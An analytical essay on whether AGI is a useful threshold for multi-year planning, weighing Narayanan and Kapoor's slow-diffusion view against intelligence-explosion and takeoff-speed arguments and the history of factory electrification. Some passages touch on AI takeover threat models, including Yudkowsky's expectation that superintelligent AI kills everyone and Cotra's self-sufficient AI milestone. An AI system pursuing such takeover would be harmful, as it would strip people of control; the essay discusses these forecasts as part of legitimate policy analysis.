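Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can see when a real milestone has happened and that it has immediate effects, and that AGI has neither property. Their example of a real milestone is the atomic bomb. Everyone watching the Manhattan Project's test in July 1945 could see that the bomb had worked, and Japan announced its surrender about a month later.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technology spreads too slowly for AGI to have immediate effects. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project dispute that the spread will be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the arrival of AGI wouldn't be observable doesn't depend on speed. They sort definitions of AGI into three groups, based on impact, internals and behaviour, and argue that each group has a fatal flaw.

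OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, specifically whether it outperforms people at economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor share this interest in impact, but they consider it a "category error" to test for it in a laboratory, because whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on laws, how firms organise themselves and what other tools exist. They add that even the *potential* to automate most work is unknowable in advance, because nobody can build a realistic enough copy of the world to test it in. A definition based on impact can therefore be applied only after the impact has occurred.

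Definitions based on internals depend on whether a system really understands causation, and whether it reasons and learns as people do. Researchers can't easily observe any of this, so they rely on outward signs such as passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Engineers then build systems that show these signs without the internals they were supposed to reveal. This matters little to a planner, because AI with very un-human internals could still take people's jobs.

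Most definitions use behaviour, which in practice means benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, has a question on parity between human and machine intelligence that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train models to pass exams, and a model that passes may still be of little use in an office.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that nobody should change their plans because a company announces it. The argument about benchmarks is the weakest of the three. It works well against a single fixed exam, but much less well against a test involving months of varied work under a hostile examiner, which is roughly what Legg and Ng propose. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that no examiner can reproduce a real workplace, and they are probably right about long, messy jobs.

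Their prediction about announcements has held up well. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others thought the improvement marginal. The same thing happened in September 2026 with Astra, a far stronger model. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes Brockman telling reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified. The novelist Robin Sloan had accepted months earlier that AGI was here, adding in a passage on Willison's weblog (2026), "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know".

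The best evidence comes from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft that made some terms depend on AGI. *Pathways to AGI* cites leaked documents with a "$100 billion definition" based on profit. Profit is easy to audit, so the threshold was observable, but it had little to do with intelligence, since a company could reach it by selling advertisements. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged. Under an amended agreement in April, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause. The companies replaced the threshold with a fixed date even though they had billions of dollars at stake and good reason to define it well.

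### Planning around a vague boundary

A boundary can be vague and still be useful. In the Forethought essay, Ord imagines hikers who see a mountain rising into the clouds. On the way up they notice a faint haze, and then they can see only ten metres, then nine, then eight. Nobody can say at which step they entered the cloud, but they were right to bring ropes for the poor visibility inside it and cameras for the view from above. The cloud stands for AGI, and the clear air above it stands for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

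This is a good answer to the claim that a threshold is useless unless someone can date the crossing. The student choosing a degree needs to know roughly whether the crossing is three years away or thirty. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's other claim, that useful automation will reach different occupations at very different times. A translator may have been unable to plan years ahead for some time already, while a dentist still can, in which case a single forecast for everyone averages over people who should be making different plans.

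Ord also concedes that such terms are "markedly less useful when you get close to them", and early in 2026 he thought the term AGI was already becoming unclear. On his account, it is becoming less useful for planning while more people want to use it that way.

The critics have also conceded that some level of AI would upset most plans. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so. The essay defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. All of them agree that if such systems were developed and deployed within ten years, "things would not be normal at all". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong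 AGI can be developed in a laboratory, because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, and think a system could reach it only through long practice in the real world.

If that is right, ability and use would grow together, and planners would be warned when the first firms handed over real work. It is surely right about some kinds of competence, since no system can get to know an insurance broker's clients without dealing with them. But the broker hires a graduate for her *ability* to get to know clients, and a developer can test a system for that ability, at least roughly, before it has dealt with any.

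Another response is to replace AGI with a milestone that is harder to argue about. Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, proposes "a completely self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems, with their chips, power plants and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. The robots would have to keep the electricity on, mine quartz pure enough for silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct buildings to house them. Later the AI would have to invent replacements for whatever ran short.

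Nobody can claim that this milestone has already been reached, which is a large advantage over AGI. Cotra thinks it might be reached within five years and more likely than not will be within ten. She expects many people who say AGI is here would find that forecast crazy. She counts this in the milestone's favour because it reveals a disagreement that phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" conceal.

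The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability, since AI that could run a power grid isn't self-sufficient while people still run it. Cotra considers this a strength. She expects chip-makers and AI companies to automate their own work as soon as they can, within a couple of years at most, and anyone who doubts that has a real disagreement with her about the future.

The milestone is still imprecise. Cotra expects a period when a few people do odd jobs around the chip factories and nobody knows whether the AI could manage without them, and there is no acceptable way to test this. The milestone also comes far too late for the student, because AI would presumably learn to reconcile accounts some time before it could rebuild a semiconductor industry from raw materials. Cotra chose it because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and she says that different purposes call for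 different milestones.

### Matching the definition to the decision

Sarma and colleagues describe 2024 wargames in which participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. The researchers advise tying safety and security measures to capability, and labour and education policy to measured economic effects.

The advice on security is sound, but the bank needs a test of the one ability that threatens it, not a definition of general intelligence. OpenAI's safety rules contain a "critical" threshold for models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that Astra was the first model the company judged to have reached this threshold, and that concern it might do so had already delayed the release. The announcement of AGI changed very little at the time,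 but this threshold changed what OpenAI did because the company had tied it to a particular danger and a particular response.

Ministries of labour and education can wait for effects more safely, because they can adjust benefits and the number of training and course places every year as wages and employment move. The student chooses only once, and by the time graduate pay has visibly fallen she has already spent the money. She needs evidence on whether AI can do the work of her chosen occupation over months, and whether firms have begun to take on fewer trainees. Broad measures of AI ability and of economic growth would both mislead her if AI affected accountancy earlier or later than the average occupation.

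The company building a power station has less use for either kind of threshold. Its revenue depends on how much computing power other companies install nearby, and investors may fund it years before AI reaches human level, or stop funding it just after.

Karnofsky's broad definition by effects suits the decision he wrote it for. A foundation or government deciding whether AI deserves a large share of its attention over twenty years needs to include every route to an enormous change, such as surveillance and automated science, and it loses little by being unable to name the year AI crosses the threshold. But someone signing a contract needs a condition that a court can check, and would do well to write down a date, as OpenAI and Microsoft did.

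## The view that ordinary multi-year plans will fail

OpenAI and Microsoft avoided an argument over how to define AGI by tying their payments to 2030 instead. They still assumed that the world of 2030 would be enough like the world of 2026 for the deal to make sense. Some writers doubt that any multi-year plan can assume this once AI can do any intellectual task. They argue that such AI could do research, and that millions of machines doing research would change the conditions people plan around faster than people could revise their plans.

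### How machines that do research would speed up change

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and people would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

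A system at the threshold only equals people, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly. Good came closest to connecting human-level machines to ultraintelligent ones in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence because human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good thought that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for twice the price. He gave no calculation for this, and he misjudged the difficulty, thinking it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

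The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more careful version of the argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Their version requires only AI that matches human researchers. Running another copy of such a system is cheap compared with training it. They estimated that the computing power available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. Starting with the equivalent of 100,000 experts, they would have 2.5 million after one year and more than 60 million after two. The world has roughly ten million human researchers, and human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

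Progress would speed up by less than the workforce grows, because discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, and people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects in a standard growth model. They calculate that to fit a century of technological progress at the recent rate into ten years, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches people, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software progress. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, and would pass 600 times its starting level in about four years.

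To illustrate that pace, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. In that decade, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

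MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that events would speed up while people and institutions kept their old pace. If everything sped up equally, the acceleration would not matter, because Kennedy would also think ten times faster. They suggest imagining the same century at its normal speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Parliaments would still have to debate each bill, and courts would still have to hear witnesses one at a time.

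### Fifty years of change in five

Suppose technology changes ten times as fast as before. A five-year plan would then span fifty years' worth of change at the old pace. A company that reviews its plans every year would review them only once per decade's worth of change, and would need to review them about every five weeks to match the amount of change it used to see between reviews. A government elected for four years would face forty years' worth of change before the next election.

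Many plans will already be under way when the speed-up begins. If it begins c years into a plan, the plan meets

c + k(T − c)

years' worth of change. The student who enrols in 2026 and breaks even in 2036 would meet 55 years of change if a tenfold speed-up began in 2031, but only 19 if it began in 2035.

More change is dangerous because a plan usually relies on several conditions at once. The student's plan relies on five: the wage gap, the costs, scarce skills, human rivals and stable laws. If each has a 2 percent chance of failing per year's worth of change, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold through five ordinary years is 0.98²⁵, or about 60 percent. Over fifty years' worth of change, the chance is 0.98²⁵⁰, or less than 1 percent.

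These sums are only as good as their assumptions:

- **One speed for everything.** MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields like mathematics and computer science, and least where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. Each plan has its own k.
- **Discovery changes daily life at once.** A new technology affects most plans only when people use it, and that could take much longer than inventing it.
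- **A constant speed.** Suppose instead that the pace started at normal and rose by the same percentage every year, and the decade still delivered a century of progress. The first five years would bring about 14 years' worth of change and the last five about 86.
- **A plan that can't hurry.** If AI helped a company build its power station m times as fast, the plan would meet only kT/m years' worth of change. It is harder to see how a four-year degree could speed up tenfold.

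The kind of change may also matter more than the amount. The financial return on an American degree has barely changed in three decades, even though the internet and the smartphone spread during that time. Fifty years' worth of change would ruin the student's plan only if it included something the last thirty years didn't, such as machines that do the graduate's job.

### Three different claims

People who say that long plans will fail may mean that nobody will be able to foresee events, that events will move too fast for anyone to respond, or that particular conditions will stop holding. A planner can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

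In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence was that fellow novelists who tried to work out where technology was going had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that it was getting closer. He also argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that did this much faster still, he reasoned, would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

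Vinge distinguished "weakly" superhuman minds, which are like human minds but run much faster, from "strongly" superhuman ones, which are better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would ever arrive at a human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of life. Only the strong kind supports the claim that events would be unforeseeable in principle, since people could eventually follow the reasoning of a fast human-like mind. Reaching human-level AI is therefore not enough to support the claim. AI would have to go far beyond human level before the plan produced its results.

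Even then, "unforeseeable" is too strong. A club chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. Vinge predicted several things about life after the singularity, including that superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows. The owners of a power station could reasonably expect it to keep obeying the laws of physics, but they could not count on still owning it. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, so about four years remain in the period he forecast.

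The claim about speed can hold even if people understand what is happening. In a compressed version of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers could have understood every option perfectly and still lacked the time to compare them. But events must change quickly relative to the people responding, and reaching human-level AI doesn't guarantee this. If chips were so scarce that a company could run only a few thousand AI researchers, science would hardly speed up. The claim requires a very large increase in research done by AI afterward, sustained for some years, but it doesn't require AI to become superintelligent overnight.

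The claim about particular conditions requires the fewest assumptions, at least for skills. Once AI can do an accountant's work more cheaply than an accountant, and firms use it, the skill is no longer scarce, even if AI never improves again. The effect on wages is less certain because Korinek's and Restrepo's models give different results for average pay, but in both the graduate loses the extra pay for rare training.

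The military balance is a harder case. Two rival states with similar amounts of threshold-level AI might stay roughly matched. MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples of how the balance could break, including a missile defence good enough for one nuclear power to attack another without fear of retaliation. Building such a defence would take new technology as well as AI that can do office work. They also note that if growth keeps accelerating, a small initial lead becomes a larger one. A state a few months behind could probably catch up in a slow takeoff but might never do so in a fast one.

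The student's plan could therefore fail without any takeoff, if the AI is cheap and employers adopt it. A navy ordering submarines for the 2040s has much more reason to worry about how fast AI improves after it reaches human level.

### Trouble before the threshold, or no warning at all

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name "slow" is misleading, because doubling output in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year. At 3 percent growth, output takes about 23 years to double.

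Christiano expects a slow takeoff in this sense. His main argument, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore build AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind first, and it will be nearly as useful. If he is right, the economy will be changing very quickly before AI can do everything a person can, and a planner who waits until then to revise a plan will be too late.

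Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, quantifies a gradual takeoff. It starts with AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends with AI that could readily automate 100 percent. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it.

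Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. His best guess is that training the second takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In his simplest calculation, human effort alone would achieve that increase in about eight years, but AI that can do part of the research shortens the time. Across many simulations with different assumptions, the median is about three years. One run in ten takes less than ten months, and one in ten takes more than twelve years. Once AI can do all the tasks, he expects superintelligence in less than a year.

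Davidson's median year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043. In his model, the easier such AI is to develop, the earlier it arrives and the shorter the takeoff tends to be. If his median takeoff of three years is right, a student who started a four-year degree when AI could automate a fifth of cognitive work would graduate at about the time superintelligence arrived, and her chosen occupation might be one that AI could already automate when she enrolled. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this sort of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. Davidson's model ignores the delay between developing an AI system and putting it to use, so disruption could come later than these intervals imply.

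Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, rejects the gradual picture. In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through the argument of *Takeoff speeds* almost line by line. Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to grow about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks regulation and habit will keep weaker AI from changing much. He notes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He also denies that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but they haven't got a tenth of the way to the moon.

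If he is right, five-year plans will keep working and look sound at every review until they all fail on the same day. The plans would do little better in Christiano's version, but people would have some years of obvious disruption in which to change them.

The historical record mostly supports Christiano. AI Impacts looked for periods when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, probably another in the six thousand years before that, and none since. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the group reports having verified only about five cases in which a technology made more than ten years of progress, at its past rate, in one step. The group is also not convinced that the ease of copying software would cause a jump. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in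 a week, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

Yudkowsky agrees that world output tends to return to its trend, but thinks it will do so only until an AI builds something that doesn't depend on the human economy. Historical data can't rule that out. AI Impacts concedes that a feedback loop, in which each improvement makes the next come a little sooner, could feel much like a jump to people living through it. But it says such loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a specific reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse try to give one with their estimates of research effort.

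### Experiments, chips and concrete

Much of research is waiting. Cells have to grow, patients have to take a drug for long enough to show whether it works, and somebody has to build the laboratory. If a share b of a project's time can't be shortened at all, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

If AI can't shorten a fraction b of the time the work takes, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/b, however large the speed-up s on the rest. A tenfold speed-up is impossible unless AI can shorten at least 90 percent of that time. If 30 percent is fixed, the limit is about 3.3, and a five-year plan would face fewer than 17 years' worth of change instead of the fifty that a tenfold speed-up would bring.

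One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's several replies is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computing could deliver a century's worth of it even if medicine stood still. The Navier–Stokes proof from Astra's developer is consistent with this, since mathematics needs no laboratory. But the reply is weak where planning is concerned. A drug company cares about the speed of drug development, and a century of progress made up largely of theorems would barely change a builder's plans.

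Their better reply is that AI could shrink the fixed share itself. Millions of AI researchers could plan each experiment much more carefully, run more experiments in parallel, and use simulations and old data to avoid others. This seems plausible for materials science and much of biology, but less so for a trial testing whether a drug is still safe after five years.

To allow for physical limits, they also raise the growth in research effort they require by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold over a decade. Even their conservative projection is a thousand times larger than that. This allowance works if enough extra thinking can compensate for the limits. But if the limits are strict, the formula stops responding to s, and a further tenfold increase in thinking changes almost nothing. Much of the disagreement about k is over how many real experiments good thinking can replace.

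Chips could be a bottleneck too. AIs doing research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. They might get round this limit by making AI software more efficient, so that the same chips support more and better AI researchers, who improve the software again. For that loop to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's efficiency, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of this is roughly even. Without it, growth depends more on new chip factories and power stations, which people will have to build until robots can. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to take over this work slowly at first, since humans would have to help make the early ones, and then very quickly.

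Taking all this into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. That confidence seems high, given how much depends on the fixed share of research time. But even a smaller speed-up could disrupt a plan. At k = 3, a ten-year project would face thirty years' worth of change, and few companies plan thirty years ahead.

### Would people see further as well?

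AI might also improve planning. Good wrote in 1965 that ultraintelligent machines would create social problems "but they might also be able to solve them". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast better than the best human forecasters and to warn governments about policies that will fail. If forecasting improved enough, a company might foresee fifty years' worth of change as clearly as it now foresees five.

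A forecast helps only if somebody acts on it in time. In a compressed Cuban Missile Crisis, an AI adviser could rank every possible reply to Khrushchev within a second, but Kennedy would still have to read the ranking, decide whether to trust it and persuade his generals. He could save time by letting the machine answer, but then he would no longer be making the decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that civil servants in sensitive jobs often can't use the best models, and that politicians tend to choose advisers for loyalty as well as skill. The same technology would also help people who want to mislead officials.

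Better foresight is a good answer to Vinge and a partial answer to the worry about speed, but it helps people less once they have committed to a plan. An excellent forecast in 2029 that accountants' pay was about to collapse would help students leaving school the next year, but a student who began an accounting degree in 2026 would already have paid for most of it.

People who hold this view still make long plans, but different ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some slow projects are no longer worth much, such as searching by hand for new drugs that AI may soon find far more quickly. They want other projects to start sooner, because treaties and institutions take years to set up and some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. For example, the United States and China might each rather have a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources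 that superintelligence brings than a one-in-five chance of getting all of them. Once one country had won, it would have no reason to offer the other a fifth.

Sarma and colleagues write that much of the preparation they recommend "may be overtaken by events entirely" if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, which they take as a reason to hurry. They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative abilities appeared in the late 2020s. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree in advance on an observable event that would trigger a change of plan, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a trigger, they fear, each advance could look too modest to justify changing course.

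## The view that most plans will survive

A trigger based on how much AI research is done by AI helps a school or a builder only if changes inside AI laboratories soon reach everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect those changes to take decades to spread. If they are right, most five-year plans will finish before AI can disrupt them, however capable AI systems are by then.

They made this case in the April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI normal but still expect it to change the world as electricity and the internet did, through a long series of products, habits and laws that people can influence along the way. In a guide published that September in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, they point out that the essay's second sentence compares AI to electricity. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the essay, gives the timescale for transformative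 effects as decades.

### From a model to a changed profession

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from invention to impact into four stages. In the first, for example, a developer builds a model that can audit a company's accounts and scores well on tests. In the second, a software firm turns it into a product that reads real ledgers, however messy, and lets an auditor check the results. In the third, auditors learn when to trust it and how to work around its mistakes. In the fourth, the profession adapts, which could mean new rules on who signs an audit, who pays when it is wrong, and how trainees learn once software does the work they used to learn on. In remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan calls adaptation the most time-consuming stage.

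Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Good test results don't guarantee a good product, because the easier a task is to benchmark, the less it tends to resemble professional work (Second Thoughts, *Lab vs. Life*). Mistakes are also more serious in some jobs than in others. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that AI tools for writing research reports are more useful than tools that shop for the user, because shopping involves costly actions in the real world. Where mistakes are serious, people are also reluctant to let a system practise on real work, which he and Kapoor think it needs.

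Laws and institutions can be even slower. Air traffic control relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that weren't causing delays, since earlier software had already made those parts efficient. In law and scientific research, competition can absorb the gains. If both sides in a lawsuit draft motions ten times as fast, the judge gets more motions to read and the case may not end any sooner.

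### What happened when factories bought electric motors

Electricity is the standard example of this kind of delay. In 1880, a typical American factory had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. All the shafting turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces what happened to this arrangement over the next fifty years.

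Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work stayed the same.

During the 1890s, some factories divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. They could shut down one group without stopping the others, and they typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel for power was at most about 3 percent of the cost of production, so even a 25 percent saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent.

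The large gains came when manufacturers gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, so that material moved steadily through the building instead of back and forth. Cranes could also travel overhead where the shafts had been. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from factories whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

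Engineers therefore knew by 1901 what the motor was good for, but nearly two more decades passed before the benefit appeared in the national figures. Electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. On an index that Devine reprints, output per hour worked rose 12 percent between 1909 and 1919 and 72 percent in the following decade. One shoe factory in Maine kept turning its old shafts with electricity until 1962.

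The surge began almost forty years after the first factory motor and about twenty years after motors reached 5 percent of capacity, which fits the usual estimate of a two-to-four-decade lag. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that the gains from steam also came late, only after 1830, because steam-powered industries at first made up so little of the economy.

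A late surge is partly a matter of arithmetic. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, notes that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after it has spread more than halfway. In a simple version, a new method cuts the cost of making something by a fraction a, and a share s of production has switched to it. Average cost is then 1 − as, where 1 is the old cost, and productivity grows at the rate

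a s′ / (1 − as)

where s′ is how fast the share is rising. New methods usually spread slowly at first, fastest around the halfway point, and slowly again at the end. If the method saves a quarter of the cost and spreads along the standard S-shaped curve, productivity growth peaks when about 54 percent of production has switched.

This pattern should worry anyone with a very long plan. A factory owner who looked at the productivity figures in 1915 would have seen no surge after thirty years of electric motors, even though the decade of fastest growth was about to begin. Suppose AI crosses the threshold in 2030 and takes twenty to forty years to transform accountancy. The student who enrolled in 2026 would break even in 2036, well before the transformation was complete. But half of her extra pay was due after about 2050, and that half would still be at risk.

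The lag also had causes that may not apply to AI. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, compared factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Those that electrified became more productive than those that didn't, and Damron also examines why some didn't switch. Factories with water power were less likely to switch than those with steam, which Damron links to money already sunk in the old equipment. Partnerships and individual owners switched less often than corporations, probably because they found it harder to raise the money. A hydroelectric plant made electrification more likely only within 30 kilometres, because the grid was still limited.

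An accounting firm doesn't have to wait for a power line, and it can try an AI system without borrowing much. Electrical technology was also unfinished in 1883. By David's account, engineers had the main parts of a universal electricity supply in place only around 1902, and counting from then, the lag was under twenty years. The remaining cause of delay was the time it took to rethink the factory, which best supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and is the hardest to quantify. David used the comparison to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity, but he warned against using it to predict how fast they would spread, and that caution also applies to AI.

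### What a system can do and what people let it do

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument depends on the difference between capability and power. Capability is a system's own capacity to do a specified task correctly, while power is its ability to change the outside world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do. In AI Snake Oil, they criticise Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" for mixing capabilities, such as proving theorems and writing good novels, with powers, such as ordering materials and directing experiments.

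A bank could have a system that makes better lending decisions than its staff and still only let it draft recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor think most firms will be similarly careful, because using AI without proper oversight is bad for business, and they want regulation to reinforce that caution where necessary.

The distinction gives Narayanan and Kapoor another reason to call a company's announcement of AGI "not an actionable event". A business can't learn from an announcement which products work, and companies have strong reasons to make such announcements regardless, since part of their market value may rest on the promise of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor advise businesses to run careful experiments on each important process before automating it, and governments to help AI spread productively and safely instead of racing to invent it. American export controls on chips, for example, might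 widen the lead over China by a few months, which matters little if the benefits take decades to arrive.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it protects planners less than it seems to, because companies that withhold power from AI can lose to competitors that don't. In the conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes a world in which people are chief executives "on paper" but have to let AI make every decision because all their rivals do. Narayanan replies that we are "definitely headed for that world", though he expects it to take decades. He compares it to how no company today could compete without the internet. The bank's right to say no therefore protects its plans only while other banks are also slow to hand decisions to AI.

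Attackers don't need permission either. Cotra points out that cautious users in medicine and law determine when AI replaces the last job, while the least cautious users determine when it first does serious harm. The bank's security plan depends on when that harm first occurs. Narayanan thought in April 2025 that cybersecurity was in "a pretty good place", because defenders can use AI too. He cited a contest run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which automated systems attacked and defended computers in seconds. He would like regular contests like this to measure whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more.

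### The cost of expecting the threshold soon

If most plans will survive, abandoning them is a mistake, and it may already be a common one in San Francisco. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, complains in his annual essay, *2025 letter* (2025), that expecting superintelligence makes thinking "obsessively short term". He says people lose interest in problems that will matter in five or ten years because they assume superintelligence will have changed everything by then. At one party, someone told Wang not to worry about the future of manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us", and at another he heard the same about climate change.

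Wang, who is not an AI sceptic, disputes the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technology that would let whoever has it dominate the world. If the first laboratory to build superintelligence wins permanently, then only things that affect the speed of AI development matter. Wang doubts that the win would be permanent, because Chinese laboratories are close behind American ones and would probably follow quickly, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen replies in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* that it mattered a great deal who got the bomb first in the Second World War, and much less who came second in the Cold War. Wang's argument is therefore stronger for countries in a long rivalry than for countries already at war.

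According to the letter, the United States has neglected the work of expanding its electricity supply, rebuilding its manufacturing, and reforming laws and regulations to let AI into medicine and legal practice. Wang thinks AI companies have hardly begun to consider these reforms. China's electricity generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024, while American capacity barely grew. Narayanan would add preparation for pandemics, where he thinks we are in a terrible position even without AI.

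Wang's evidence that AGI talk causes the neglect is thin. American generating capacity stopped growing long before most people had heard of AGI, and companies that expect AGI soon are among the most eager buyers of power. The evidence on manufacturing and climate consists mostly of remarks at parties. But the argument holds even if the habit isn't widespread, because giving up on a good plan sacrifices a lot even when the threshold may be close. Suppose a new power line would return three times its cost if ordinary conditions last, and nothing if AI overturns them. It would be worth building unless the chance of AI overturning them were above two in three.

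### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving people access to a technology is not the same as getting them to use it well. This is their answer to the most obvious objection, that people can use AI by opening a web page, without rebuilding a factory. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users quickly, but by their account it took about another year to gain the next 100 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using one on any given day.

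That last example partly weakens their case. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added software that chose the right model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. The apparently slow change in habits had been mostly due to a badly designed menu, and one update fixed much of the problem. A software update won't remove other delays, such as laws on who may sign an audit, but it is hard to tell in advance which kind of delay a particular job has.

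Capable AI might also help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, a system at the threshold could study how an office works and propose a better arrangement. Cotra suspects that AI's unreliability comes from one or two missing abilities, especially noticing its own mistakes and learning from a few examples. If AI reached human level at those, companies might not have to collect large amounts of data for every occupation. She imagines that after ten million attempts at video games, a system could learn a lawyer's job from ten thousand examples instead of ten million.

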